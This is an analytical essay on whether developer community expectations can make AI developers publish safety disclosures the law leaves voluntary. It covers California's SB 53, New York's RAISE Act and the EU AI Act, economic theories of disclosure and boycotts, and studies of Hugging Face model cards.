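# Can developer community expectations enforce AI safety disclosure where regulation does not?

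## What safety disclosure is and what the law leaves voluntary

Safety disclosure is published information about an AI model's hazards, failures, safety tests and safeguards. Model developers (the companies, laboratories and individuals that train and release models) publish some of it because the law requires it, and more because customers, journalists, rival researchers or programmers expect it. The relevant programmers here are *downstream developers*, the people and companies that build software on a model someone else trained. They often share a *community expectation*, a view of what model developers should publish, which has no legal force. The question is whether this expectation can make model developers publish information about risk that the law lets them withhold.

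Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, was a downstream developer when it built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (eWeek, 2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the model's origin after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. That answered the users' question about where the model came from. Questions about how a base model fails, however, are for the company that trained it, because a downstream developer can share only its own test results and what that company has published.

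Sometimes there is little safety information to pass on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found no safety-specific fields for about a quarter of them. Suppose a small firm picks one of the models without these fields for a customer-service agent, and the maker has published no safety report elsewhere. The firm can read how to install the model, what the license allows and how the model scored on coding problems, but not whether anyone tried to get it to give dangerous instructions, or what happened when they did. The firm can ask the maker, run its own tests, choose another model or ship the product anyway. Shipping anyway is easiest, but it puts no pressure on the maker.

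### The documents and what they contain

Hugging Face is a *model hub*, a site where developers publish and document models for others to download. Most open models have only *open weights*, meaning that the developer releases the numerical parameters that training produced, so others can run and modify the model, but withholds the training code and data.

The usual document on a hub is the *model card*, a short text on a model's uses, training, evaluation and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed it in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. As Chae and colleagues recount, the framework moved to Hugging Face with its originators, and the company turned the card into a text file with a block of machine-readable metadata at the top. The sections on bias, risks and limitations stayed optional, so a developer can post a card that looks finished but contains no warning.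 Frontier laboratories, which train the most capable models, publish a longer safety report, usually called a *system card*, with each major release.

Both kinds of card report *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model does. A *benchmark* is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so people can compare models by their scores. A result is reproducible if someone outside the company can run the same test and get about the same score.

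Safety disclosure covers how a model fails and how people can misuse it, including which harmful requests it answered in testing, how often its safeguards failed, and what the developer did about it. Much of a model card serves other purposes. Some of it explains how to use the model, such as its languages, file formats, license and intended purposes, and some advertises the model's abilities, mostly through benchmark scores. The same score can be both advertising and a warning. A high score at finding software flaws may appeal to a security firm but worry a hospital with old computers. A score counts as safety disclosure if readers can use it to judge a danger. They can do so when the developer reports scores with the safeguards on and off, but not when it reports only a leaderboard rank.

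### Legal duties as of December 2026

The American law that bears most directly on publication is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require standardized safety and transparency disclosures from frontier developers. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It singles out "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

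Whether a developer must disclose anything about risk depends on that revenue line. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA document archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. The report must give the developer's web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Almost all of this is instructions for use, so a company with less than $500 million of revenue can train an enormous model and meet this duty without disclosing how the model fails.

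Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. With each new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. They can include this information in a system card or model card. The section on publication sets no minimum level of detail for the summaries. It also lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit.

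The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes biased hiring advice, invented facts and leaks of one customer's data, which downstream developers are far more likely to encounter.

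Some of the information California requires goes only to officials. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also send that office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The act exempts these reports and summaries from the state's public-records law. Beginning in 2027, the public will get an annual report with anonymized and aggregated incident data.

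Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and borrows its language on transparency reports. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may also write further publication rules. Illinois and Connecticut have enacted frontier-AI laws too, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a survey by Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers.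 The survey describes the large developers that such measures regulate as "a small club".

The European Union's AI Act, which began to apply to general-purpose models on August 2, 2025, sets a lower threshold. It presumes "systemic risk" in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The most useful provision for downstream developers is Article 53(1)(b), which, as Chae and colleagues summarize it, requires a provider to make documentation available to companies that intend to build its model into their own systems. Providers can comply through a code of practice, whose documentation form covers training data, capabilities, limitations and intended use. The duty is to business users, so a provider could in principle meet it without telling the public anything. The act also generally exempts models under a free and open-source license from this duty,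 unless they carry systemic risk. A downstream developer who downloads a mid-sized open model therefore often has no right to documentation under that article.

No federal statute overrides the American state laws, though attempts to pass one continue. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The Attorney General followed with a memorandum to staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The department has since moved to intervene in xAI's suit against a Colorado law, but that law concerns algorithmic discrimination, not safety disclosure.

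The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, is the bill in Congress closest to a single national rule. Its original text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, co-sponsor Lori Trahan released an outline of a rewrite that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In both versions, the bill covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, so it would do nothing for smaller models.

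The White House has meanwhile relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment;
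- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of the above.

The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves". The reports it provides for go to the board. None of the four layers includes publication, so a company could apparently honor all of them and tell downstream developers nothing new. A separate federal scheme is even less open. The government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supports an executive order of June 2, 2026, was still confidential on September 9, when the advocacy group ARI (2026) and others wrote to the President to ask for its release.

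### What stays voluntary

Models below the thresholds are the largest gap. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. Until then, the frontier laws leave the makers of these models to decide what to publish about hazards.

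Most fine-tuned models, which are existing models that a developer has trained further, fall into the same gap. California adds the computing used for later modifications to that of the original training run, so an adapted model can exceed the threshold. If a base model took 3 × 10^25 operations and another company used three times as many to adapt it, roughly the proportion that Cursor gave for Composer 2, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. That is over the threshold, but the adapting company performed only 9 × 10^25 of those operations. The act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used" the threshold amount of computing, and it is unclear whether somebody else's operations count. It is also unclear whether the definition covers a company that lightly adapts a model already over the threshold. A light adaptation that leaves the total under the threshold carries no duty.

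Even the largest companies choose how much to reveal about their tests. California requires summaries of risk assessments and their results. It does not require the test questions, the number of attempts, the scoring rule or the settings, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests without them. It also does not require developers to publish benchmark scores or to make published scores reproducible.

One provision of SB 53 also covers statements that a company volunteers. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This should make these companies' voluntary statements more believable, but it may also give their lawyers a reason to advise them to disclose less.

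### When an expectation counts as enforcement

A community expectation enforces disclosure if and only if the developer publishes something it would otherwise have withheld, the content helps a reader judge risk, and the practice lasts even when it goes against the developer's interests.

Of these, what a developer would otherwise have withheld is the hardest to establish, as the history of SB 53 shows. The legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. The frameworks came before the statute, so its requirements did not produce them. Downstream developers may have prompted them, but so may governments, investors, employees, or the hope of heading off a law. Since January 2026, the evidence from large laboratories has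 been even harder to interpret, because a company that publishes its framework is now complying with California law. Clearer evidence comes from models below the thresholds and from details that no statute requires.

The condition on content excludes documents that give readers no new information about danger. California's basic transparency report, which includes a release date and a list of languages, would not meet this condition.

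Developers' expectations enforce disclosure only if they lead a laboratory to publish safety results when it has a reason not to. Publishing is easy when the results are good and there is no rush. It is harder when a test goes badly, a rival is about to launch, or a published failure could lead to a lawsuit. If a laboratory publishes safety results for three releases but skips them for the fourth to save two weeks, downstream developers benefited from the earlier disclosures only because publishing suited the laboratory, and their expectations did not enforce it.

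## How an expectation can change what a developer publishes

Downstream developers can make a laboratory publish safety results it would rather leave out only if several steps happen in order. Enough developers must agree that the results should be published, and someone must notice that they are missing. Someone must then respond by taking business elsewhere or complaining publicly. Finally, the laboratory must judge that this response would hurt it more than publishing the results. If any step fails, the pressure has no effect. For example, developers who would have left over a missing report will stay if nobody tells them it is missing.

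Even noticing that a safety report is missing takes some work, because the software runs without it. Only people who knew to expect a report will miss it. If a laboratory drops one test from a long system card, probably only readers who compare the card with the previous one will notice.

### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what dissatisfied customers can do in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain, which he called *voice*. A downstream developer can exit by moving a product to another company's model. Voice might be a question on the model's discussion page, a critical post or a blunt email to a sales representative.

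Exit costs a company money but gives it very little information about why customers left. First Things' *Exit and Voice* quotes Hirschman's remark that customers who leave avoid any confrontation, and that the organization learns how it is doing from "a set of statistics". A fall in usage looks the same whether customers left over a missing safety report, a higher price or a faster rival. A laboratory that sees only the fall may well cut its price in response. Customers who leave over safety therefore have to give that reason if they want the laboratory to publish a safety report.

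Complaining takes little effort and tells a company why its customers are unhappy, but it puts little pressure on the company unless something might follow from it. Cursor revealed little when it confirmed where Composer 2 came from, because its users had already found the evidence. Publishing unflattering test results would reveal much more. Complaints probably have most of their effect indirectly, by alerting other customers to the omission and persuading some of them to leave.

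Exit (leaving a supplier) can also weaken voice (complaining to it). Hirschman observed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the company loses its most demanding critics. A medical software firm that reads safety reports closely may rule out a laboratory that doesn't publish them at the start and never tell it why.

### Why one user gains little by acting alone

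Customers can read a public safety report even if they did nothing to obtain it, so each has a reason to let others do the work. Economists call this the free-rider problem. One customer is also usually too small for the company to notice, which is the small-agent problem. John and Klein (2003) point out in *The Boycott Puzzle* that consumer boycotts suffer from both problems, so an individual seems to have little or no motive to take part. According to Esade's *Can individual consumers determine the success of a boycott?*, most boycotts fail.

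An invented example shows how individual incentives can work against disclosure. An AI company has 10,000 customers, each paying $5,000 a year, and would publish its test results if 330 of them were about to leave. The results are worth $1,000 to each customer, who could then skip some testing. Moving to another model costs a customer $3,000 in programmers' time. If 330 customers moved, they would spend about $1 million in total and produce a benefit of $10 million across all customers. But if each customer has only a one-in-a-hundred chance that its own move decides whether the company publishes, it would spend $3,000 for an expected gain of $10, so it stays.

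Some people boycott anyway. *Why we Boycott* (Klein, Smith and John, 2004) examines a real boycott of a multinational company that had closed factories. Consumers who thought the closures egregious were more likely to join, though only a minority did. The desire to make a difference also predicted participation. A minority would be enough in the example above, where 330 customers are 3.3% of the total. However, a shopper can change brands in a minute without having to justify it to anyone. A programmer who wants to replace a working model has to justify the expense to an employer, who may not be persuaded by "they did not publish their test results". Complaining avoids most of this difficulty, which is one reason to expect more complaints than departures.

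### Silence as bad news

In economic theory, buyers can push sellers to disclose without organizing a protest, provided they draw the right conclusion from silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained this with boxes of apples. A seller knows how many apples are in a closed box, and buyers can tell from its size that it holds at most 100. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Once buyers reason like this, a seller with even one apple does better to give the number.

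The result is known as *unravelling*, because the sellers with the best results stop being silent first, and the others follow in turn. For example, suppose five model developers run the same 100 attacks on their own models, and the attacks succeed 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 times respectively. If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average, 30. The developers with 10 and 20 then gain by publishing. The average among the remaining three is now 40, so the developer with 30 publishes too. The average of the last two is 45, so the developer with 40 also publishes, and buyers can infer that the one still silent had 50.

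Grossman showed that this holds not only for competing sellers but also for a monopolist, even one who will never deal with the same buyer again. This is relevant to frontier AI, where buyers have few sellers to choose from. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion from what he called a persuasion game. A salesman can report or conceal each fact he has about a product, but cannot misreport any. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any withheld fact is very unfavorable, so the salesman can do no better than disclose everything.

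If AI worked like this, downstream developers would treat a missing safety test as a failed one, and every laboratory except the worst would publish. But Chae and colleagues found that many popular models on Hugging Face have no safety-specific fields. So at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for AI, and several are doubtful.

### Testing the assumptions on AI

Buyers must be able to check what a seller tells them. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone can check on a scale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to check. AI companies make both kinds of claim. If a developer reports how often its model refused the prompts in a public test set, outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test, but they can't check a claim like "our safest model yet". Results from tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons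 are harder to check than results from public test sets, because developers have good reason to keep the questions secret.

Grossman suggested that a warranty could also signal quality when buyers cannot check it themselves. A carmaker does not have to prove that its engines are good if it pays for every breakdown, and buyers should be suspicious of one that offers less than full cover. His argument assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the product. With AI, it also depends on the downstream developer, who writes the instructions and decides which files and tools the model can reach. A model developer that insured every customer against failure would be paying for other people's mistakes, so buyers can infer little about a model from a missing warranty.

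Unravelling also requires that developers lose almost nothing by publishing. Writing up finished tests takes fairly little work, but revealing the results can harm the developer. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets others defend themselves, for instance by patching vulnerable software. It also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival may speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more from this, so it keeps quiet more often. In one numerical illustration, advanced laboratories publish 18% of their dangerous findings and the others publish 28%. Ding chose the inputs, so these are not estimates of what real laboratories do. Still, the example illustrates how silence can stop being a reliable sign of a bad product, since a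 company may keep quiet because it has the most to lose from a rival's attention.

In this model, approval from downstream developers would act as a reward for reporting. When Ding raises the reward substantially, the two publication rates rise to 33% and 50%, but the rival speeds up after every warning instead of after 61% of them. An accident becomes more likely than if nobody could issue warnings at all. A confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem greatly reduces this effect in the model, but it would leave most downstream developers as uninformed as before.

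Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. In Grossman's model, they know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom assumes that buyers can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he acknowledged was an extreme assumption. A downstream developer reading a model card with no safety results usually cannot tell whether the maker ran tests and disliked the results or never ran any. Makers with bad results can therefore stay silent and pass for ones that never tested, and the availability of this excuse may even discourage testing. California's law makes the excuse harder for large frontier developers to use, but the doubt remains for smaller companies.

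Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favorable ones. A system card may contain hundreds of results, of which a busy programmer reads perhaps ten, so even a truthful developer can put the ten most favorable at the top.

Finally, Grossman assumed that all buyers are alike and so agree on which product is better. Downstream developers do not always agree about safety. A bank may want a model that refuses anything suspicious, while a security firm may want one that will write attack code for its tests. If a model's refusal rate is not published, the omission would count against the model for the bank but might make it more attractive to the security firm.

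### How much people trust silence in experiments

Even if claims were checkable, publishing were free and everyone knew that the seller had the facts, buyers would still have to distrust silence, and many people do not distrust it enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and a receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

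In theory, receivers should guess 1 when a sender stays silent, and every sender with a higher number should reveal it. In the experiment, senders revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about the withheld numbers. For example, if senders stay silent whenever they hold a 1 or a 2, and each number is equally likely, the hidden number averages 1.5. If receivers guess 2.5 instead, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it.

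The senders seem to have understood this. When Jin and colleagues asked participants what they expected the other side to do, senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld. If model developers judge their customers equally well, they will withhold results for as long as customers tolerate it.

Receivers trusted too much when they did not get repeated feedback, and downstream developers get very little feedback. Someone who chooses a model without a safety report rarely learns what the missing results were, unless the model fails in public or an outsider tests it. By then the developer may have moved on to a newer model. Professional programmers may be warier than the receivers in an experiment, but they also face a harder problem, since the receivers at least knew that the sender had seen a number.

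### The developer's calculation

A simple inequality puts the steps together. A model developer that cares only about money publishes if

q × s × R > c + d

Here q is the chance that people notice the omission, R is the developer's revenue, and s is the share of that revenue the developer would lose if people noticed. The cost of producing the report is c, and d is the harm to the developer from what the report reveals, such as lost sales, lawsuits or help to a rival.

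An invented company with $50 million in revenue is deciding whether to publish a report. The report would cost $0.3 million to produce, and publishing it would do $1 million of harm to the company, for a total cost of $1.3 million. If the company doesn't publish, there is an 80% chance that people notice. If customers who bring in 2% of revenue would then leave, the expected cost of silence is 0.8 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $0.8 million, so the company stays silent. If customers who bring in 5% would leave, the expected cost is $2 million, so the company publishes. The break-even point is 3.25% of revenue, or 325 of the 10,000 equal customers in the earlier example.

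The break-even point moves a good deal when the other numbers change:

| Change to the example | Share of revenue that must be ready to leave |
|---|---|
| None | 3.25% |
| Half of each lost dollar would have gone on running costs | 6.5% |
| The chance of noticing falls from 80% to 30% | 8.7% |
| The harm from the contents rises from $1 million to $5 million | 13.25% |

The last row is the most worrying because the harm to the company is likely to be largest when the results are worst, and those are the results downstream developers most need to see. Good results can make d negative because they attract customers, and a developer then publishes without any pressure. Even a warning can be good advertising. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive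 called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

Complaints can raise both q and s, because they spread the news and give people a reason to act on it. Shared testing tools can lower c. Downstream developers have less influence over d. They also have little leverage over companies that give their models away, because these companies lose no revenue when a user stops downloading a free model. For such a company, R has to represent whatever it gains from wide use, such as paid hosting, investment or reputation, which respond slowly, if at all, to lost users. The inequality also leaves out the option of publishing a report that reveals almost nothing but may quiet the complaints.

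### Harm to people who are not customers

Developer pressure works well on price and speed. A customer who pays too much or waits too long bears the full loss, notices it within days, and gains by switching even if nobody else does.

Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on other people. If a model helps a criminal write convincing fraudulent emails, most of the victims have no contract with the model's developer, and so no business to take elsewhere. A company that uses the same model to summarize invoices could switch to another, but it has lost nothing from the fraud. It might leave out of principle, as some boycotters do, or because it fears embarrassment. Otherwise the danger to strangers does not affect its choice of model, and s stays small however serious the danger is.

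Some safety failures hurt the customer. A support agent that invents a refund policy or leaks a client's records causes trouble for the firm that deployed it, so the firm has a selfish reason to ask about such failures before it buys. Pressure from developers should therefore be strongest on this kind of risk, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out, and weakest on the dangers the definition covers, such as expert help with a biological weapon. For the largest laboratories, law and customers may partly fill each other's gaps. But a smaller developer whose model could give the same help has no duty under SB 53 to disclose it, and its customers have no special reason to ask, since its silence puts them in no more danger than anyone else.

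## What developers look for when they choose a model

A laboratory can lose customers over a missing safety report only if some of them wanted to read one. The inequality above used an invented number for *s*, the share of revenue the laboratory would lose. Surveys, download counts and records of code changes give some idea of the real share, though most of this evidence concerns documentation in general rather than safety.

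### What developers say matters to them

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, asked model developers and downstream developers largely the same questions. They collected data on 505,277 language models on Hugging Face and found public email addresses for 5,981 of the people who had published them. To find downstream developers, they searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, for applications that load a Hugging Face model, which gave them another 20,787 addresses. In April and May 2026 they wrote to a random sample from each list, and then to people who had contributed in the previous six months. They received replies from 50 of 697 model developers and 95 of 1,838 downstream developers.

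The figures are rough because about one in twenty downstream developers answered. Those who did probably care more about documentation than most, since they were willing to spend 15 to 20 minutes on questions about choosing and documenting models.

The respondents rated how much each of ten kinds of information matters when they select a model. Model developers rated them too, since many build on other people's models. The table shows the share of each group that chose the top rating, "critical".

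| Information about the model | Downstream developers | Model developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 40.3% | 51.2% |
| Documentation | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| License | 34.7% | 48.8% |
| Benchmark or leaderboard results | 26.4% | 22.0% |
| Which base model it came from | 25.0% | 48.8% |
| Example code | 22.2% | 9.8% |
| Task label | 19.4% | 31.7% |
| Download statistics | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| Known organization | 12.5% | 9.8% |
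| Likes | 8.3% | 2.4% |

Ajibode and colleagues found that downstream developers choosing a model put its size only slightly ahead of its documentation. The reported percentages all fit a total of 72 answers, which would make the gap 29 people to 27. When the researchers also counted the lower ratings, documentation was slightly ahead.

The ten options did not include safety information, such as safety test results, known failures or safeguards, so respondents could not indicate whether they look for it. Someone who rated documentation as critical may have been thinking of a section on the model's limitations or of the installation instructions. The ratings therefore show that documentation attracts users, but not whether safety disclosure does.

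In a separate question about risk, respondents picked their three main worries about reusing a model from a list of eleven. Downstream developers most often chose performance that does not match the developer's claims (42.1%), incomplete or unclear documentation (31.6%) and results they cannot reproduce (25.3%). Fewer chose the two options that clearly concern safety, which were hidden biases in a model's output (20.0%) and security vulnerabilities in its weights or code (18.9%). The list had no option for dangerous instructions, misuse by criminals or safeguards that fail. The answers fit the expectation that customers worry mostly about harm to their own projects, but respondents had little chance to express any other worry.

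Ajibode and colleagues also asked which governance measures would most improve the supply of models. Model developers favored standard naming rules, enforced version numbers and a graph showing which models descend from which. Downstream developers favored a mandatory template for model cards, required disclosure of the models and training data a model depends on, and standard naming rules. One downstream developer wanted the template to ensure that "dataset provenance, intended use, and limitations are covered before publishing". The limitations section is the part of an ordinary model card closest to safety disclosure, so this is some sign of demand for such disclosure. However, the hub would impose a mandatory template, so users would not have to demand disclosure themselves.

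### What they do when documentation is missing

Many model developers admit that their documentation has gaps. Only 22% told Ajibode and colleagues that they fully document more than four-fifths of the models they release. The main reason was time, with about 64% saying that deadlines often or always get in the way. Only 28% said the same of low demand for detailed documentation, and 13% of worries about competitors.

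In terms of the earlier inequality, these developers skip documentation mostly because of *c*, the effort of producing it, and seldom because of *d*, the harm from what it reveals. That is encouraging, because tools and templates can reduce the effort. But the question was about documentation of every kind, and publishing a failed safety test might embarrass a developer in a way that publishing training settings rarely does.

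When a model's documentation lacks details they need, downstream developers mostly look for them in code repositories, research papers and online discussions, or run small tests of their own. If that fails, they drop the model. One respondent described checking other sources, running experiments, and then deciding whether to "switch to a better-documented alternative". Another avoids using poorly documented models in finished products.

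Some users do leave over poor documentation, which gives developer pressure the sanction it needs, but they tend to leave quietly. Ajibode and colleagues observe that downstream developers adapt their own checks instead of asking for the missing information. Like the firm that Hirschman's customers leave, the model developer may see slightly fewer downloads and never learn why.

Testing works reasonably well for the things most downstream developers want to know. A small team can measure in an afternoon how much memory a model needs or how accurately it sorts invoices. Very few teams can find out whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and hardly any have a business reason to try. A team that has found the missing information relevant to its product may feel no need for the rest. Only 8.6% of the downstream developers who answered a question about how hard it is to select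 a model called it hard.

### What model cards contained in 2022

The largest early count of model documentation does not show developers supplying more safety disclosure over time, as one might expect if users rewarded it. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched each card's headings and text for keywords to determine which of the usual sections it contained.

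| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even the 2.0% for environmental impact owes little to effort by model developers, since automated training tools wrote most of those sections.

The most popular models were more than twice as likely as the average to have a limitations section, and the gap for citation sections was much wider. Many top models came from research groups, which write papers and are used to listing limitations in them. This is a likelier explanation for both gaps than users preferring models whose makers admit their faults, since few people choose a model because its card explains how to cite it. The journal version of the study, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards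 characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), supports this explanation by showing that organizations filled in the limitations section more often than individuals did, at various levels of popularity. The limitations gap also shrinks quickly below the very top, and only 22.1% of cards for the 1,000 most-downloaded models had the section.

Limitations sections became rarer between 2020 and 2022. Liang and colleagues estimated a fall of about 0.3 percentage points a week after controlling for model type. The hub was doubling in size every 22 weeks, so newcomers who documented their models less thoroughly may explain much of the decline. Still, if limitations sections had attracted many users, some of those newcomers would presumably have added them too.

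Including the section also doesn't guarantee safety disclosure. Some sections covered technical matters such as the longest text a model can read, and most of those in the top 100 included a disclaimer. A Hugging Face study of its users found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write, which may lead many people to leave them out.

### An experiment with 42 new cards

Popular models may have fuller cards because documentation attracts users, or because makers give more attention to models with many users. To separate these explanations, Liang and colleagues ran an experiment in November 2022. They chose 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models, each with no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for them, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 cards in the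 week of November 7 and 16 in the week of November 14, and compared downloads over the three weeks before and after.

Downloads also change for reasons unrelated to cards, such as holidays. The team therefore tracked 92 similar models whose cards they left alone, and applied a method called *difference-in-differences*. The method subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that received new cards. The team wrote it as an equation:

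Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃(T × P)

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its own average before the experiment, so that a few heavily downloaded models do not dominate the results. T is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for the others, and P is 1 after the upload and 0 before it. β₀ is the comparison group's starting level, β₁ is any initial difference between the groups, and β₂ is the change in the comparison group. β₃ is the extra change among models with new cards, which is the effect the team wanted to measure.

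For example, suppose Y rises from 1.0 to 1.3 for models with new cards and from 1.0 to 1.1 for the others. Then β₂ is 0.1 and β₃ is 0.2, so the cards raised downloads by 20% of their earlier level. This conclusion holds only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new cards.

Results differed between the two batches. In the November 14 batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly. In the November 7 batch, downloads rose 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%, and nearly all of it came from the 16 models in the November 14 batch.

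Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the November 7 batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison group was meant to control for such shared disturbances. With groups this small, chance is at least as good an explanation. The journal version gives the experiment less prominence, leaving it out of the abstract and presenting it in a supplementary figure.

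Even a clear result would not have shown that users reward safety disclosure. Each model went from almost no documentation to a full card with a description, instructions and everything else, and users may have come for the instructions. Testing safety disclosure would require cards that are equally long and useful, some with safety results and some without. Some of those results would have to be bad, because a card that reports a failed test might well lower downloads. Developers deciding whether to publish a failed test need to know about that effect, and an experiment with generally helpful cards cannot measure it.

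### Popularity and safety information

More recent data confirm that popular models have fuller cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 66,909 models on Hugging Face in February 2026 and compared the top tenth by downloads with the bottom four-fifths. The popular models' cards had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the others, and contained more code examples and more links to papers. The difference is modest. A randomly chosen card from the popular group would be longer than one from the other group about 65% of the time.

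None of the 31 features that Wu and colleagues measured captures safety content. In a separate keyword check of 18 popular model cards, they found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. They did not check unpopular cards, so there is no baseline for judging whether 12 out of 18 is high.

An earlier study, *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), scored models' documentation on five sections, one of which was limitations. The 1,000 most popular of 15,000 models scored higher than the 1,000 least popular. But the study combined the five sections and other data into a single score rather than scoring limitations separately. It also warns that models might have gained documentation because they had become popular.

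Chae and colleagues looked more directly at safety content and found no such link. In their January 2026 sample of the 500 most-downloaded models, 99.6% had a card, but only 75.2% had safety-specific fields. They counted words related to governance in each card, such as "privacy", "bias" and "weapon", and compared the counts with downloads. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in these counts.

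The company behind a model was a better predictor of how many of these words its card contained. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many, while those for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, contained few. Qwen still made up almost a fifth of the 500. Chae and colleagues concluded that governance documentation reflects each developer's own habits and is not "demand-driven".

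That conclusion is probably right, but a sample of only popular models cannot establish it. If a good safety section lifted an obscure model from 50,000th place to 5,000th, and only ability and price mattered above that level, safety disclosure would bring in many users, but a study of the top 500 would not show this effect. Wu and colleagues could find a link between popularity and card length partly because they included models that few people use.

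The sample shows that a model can succeed without safety disclosure. About 124 of the models had cards with no safety-specific fields, and users still downloaded them in very large numbers.

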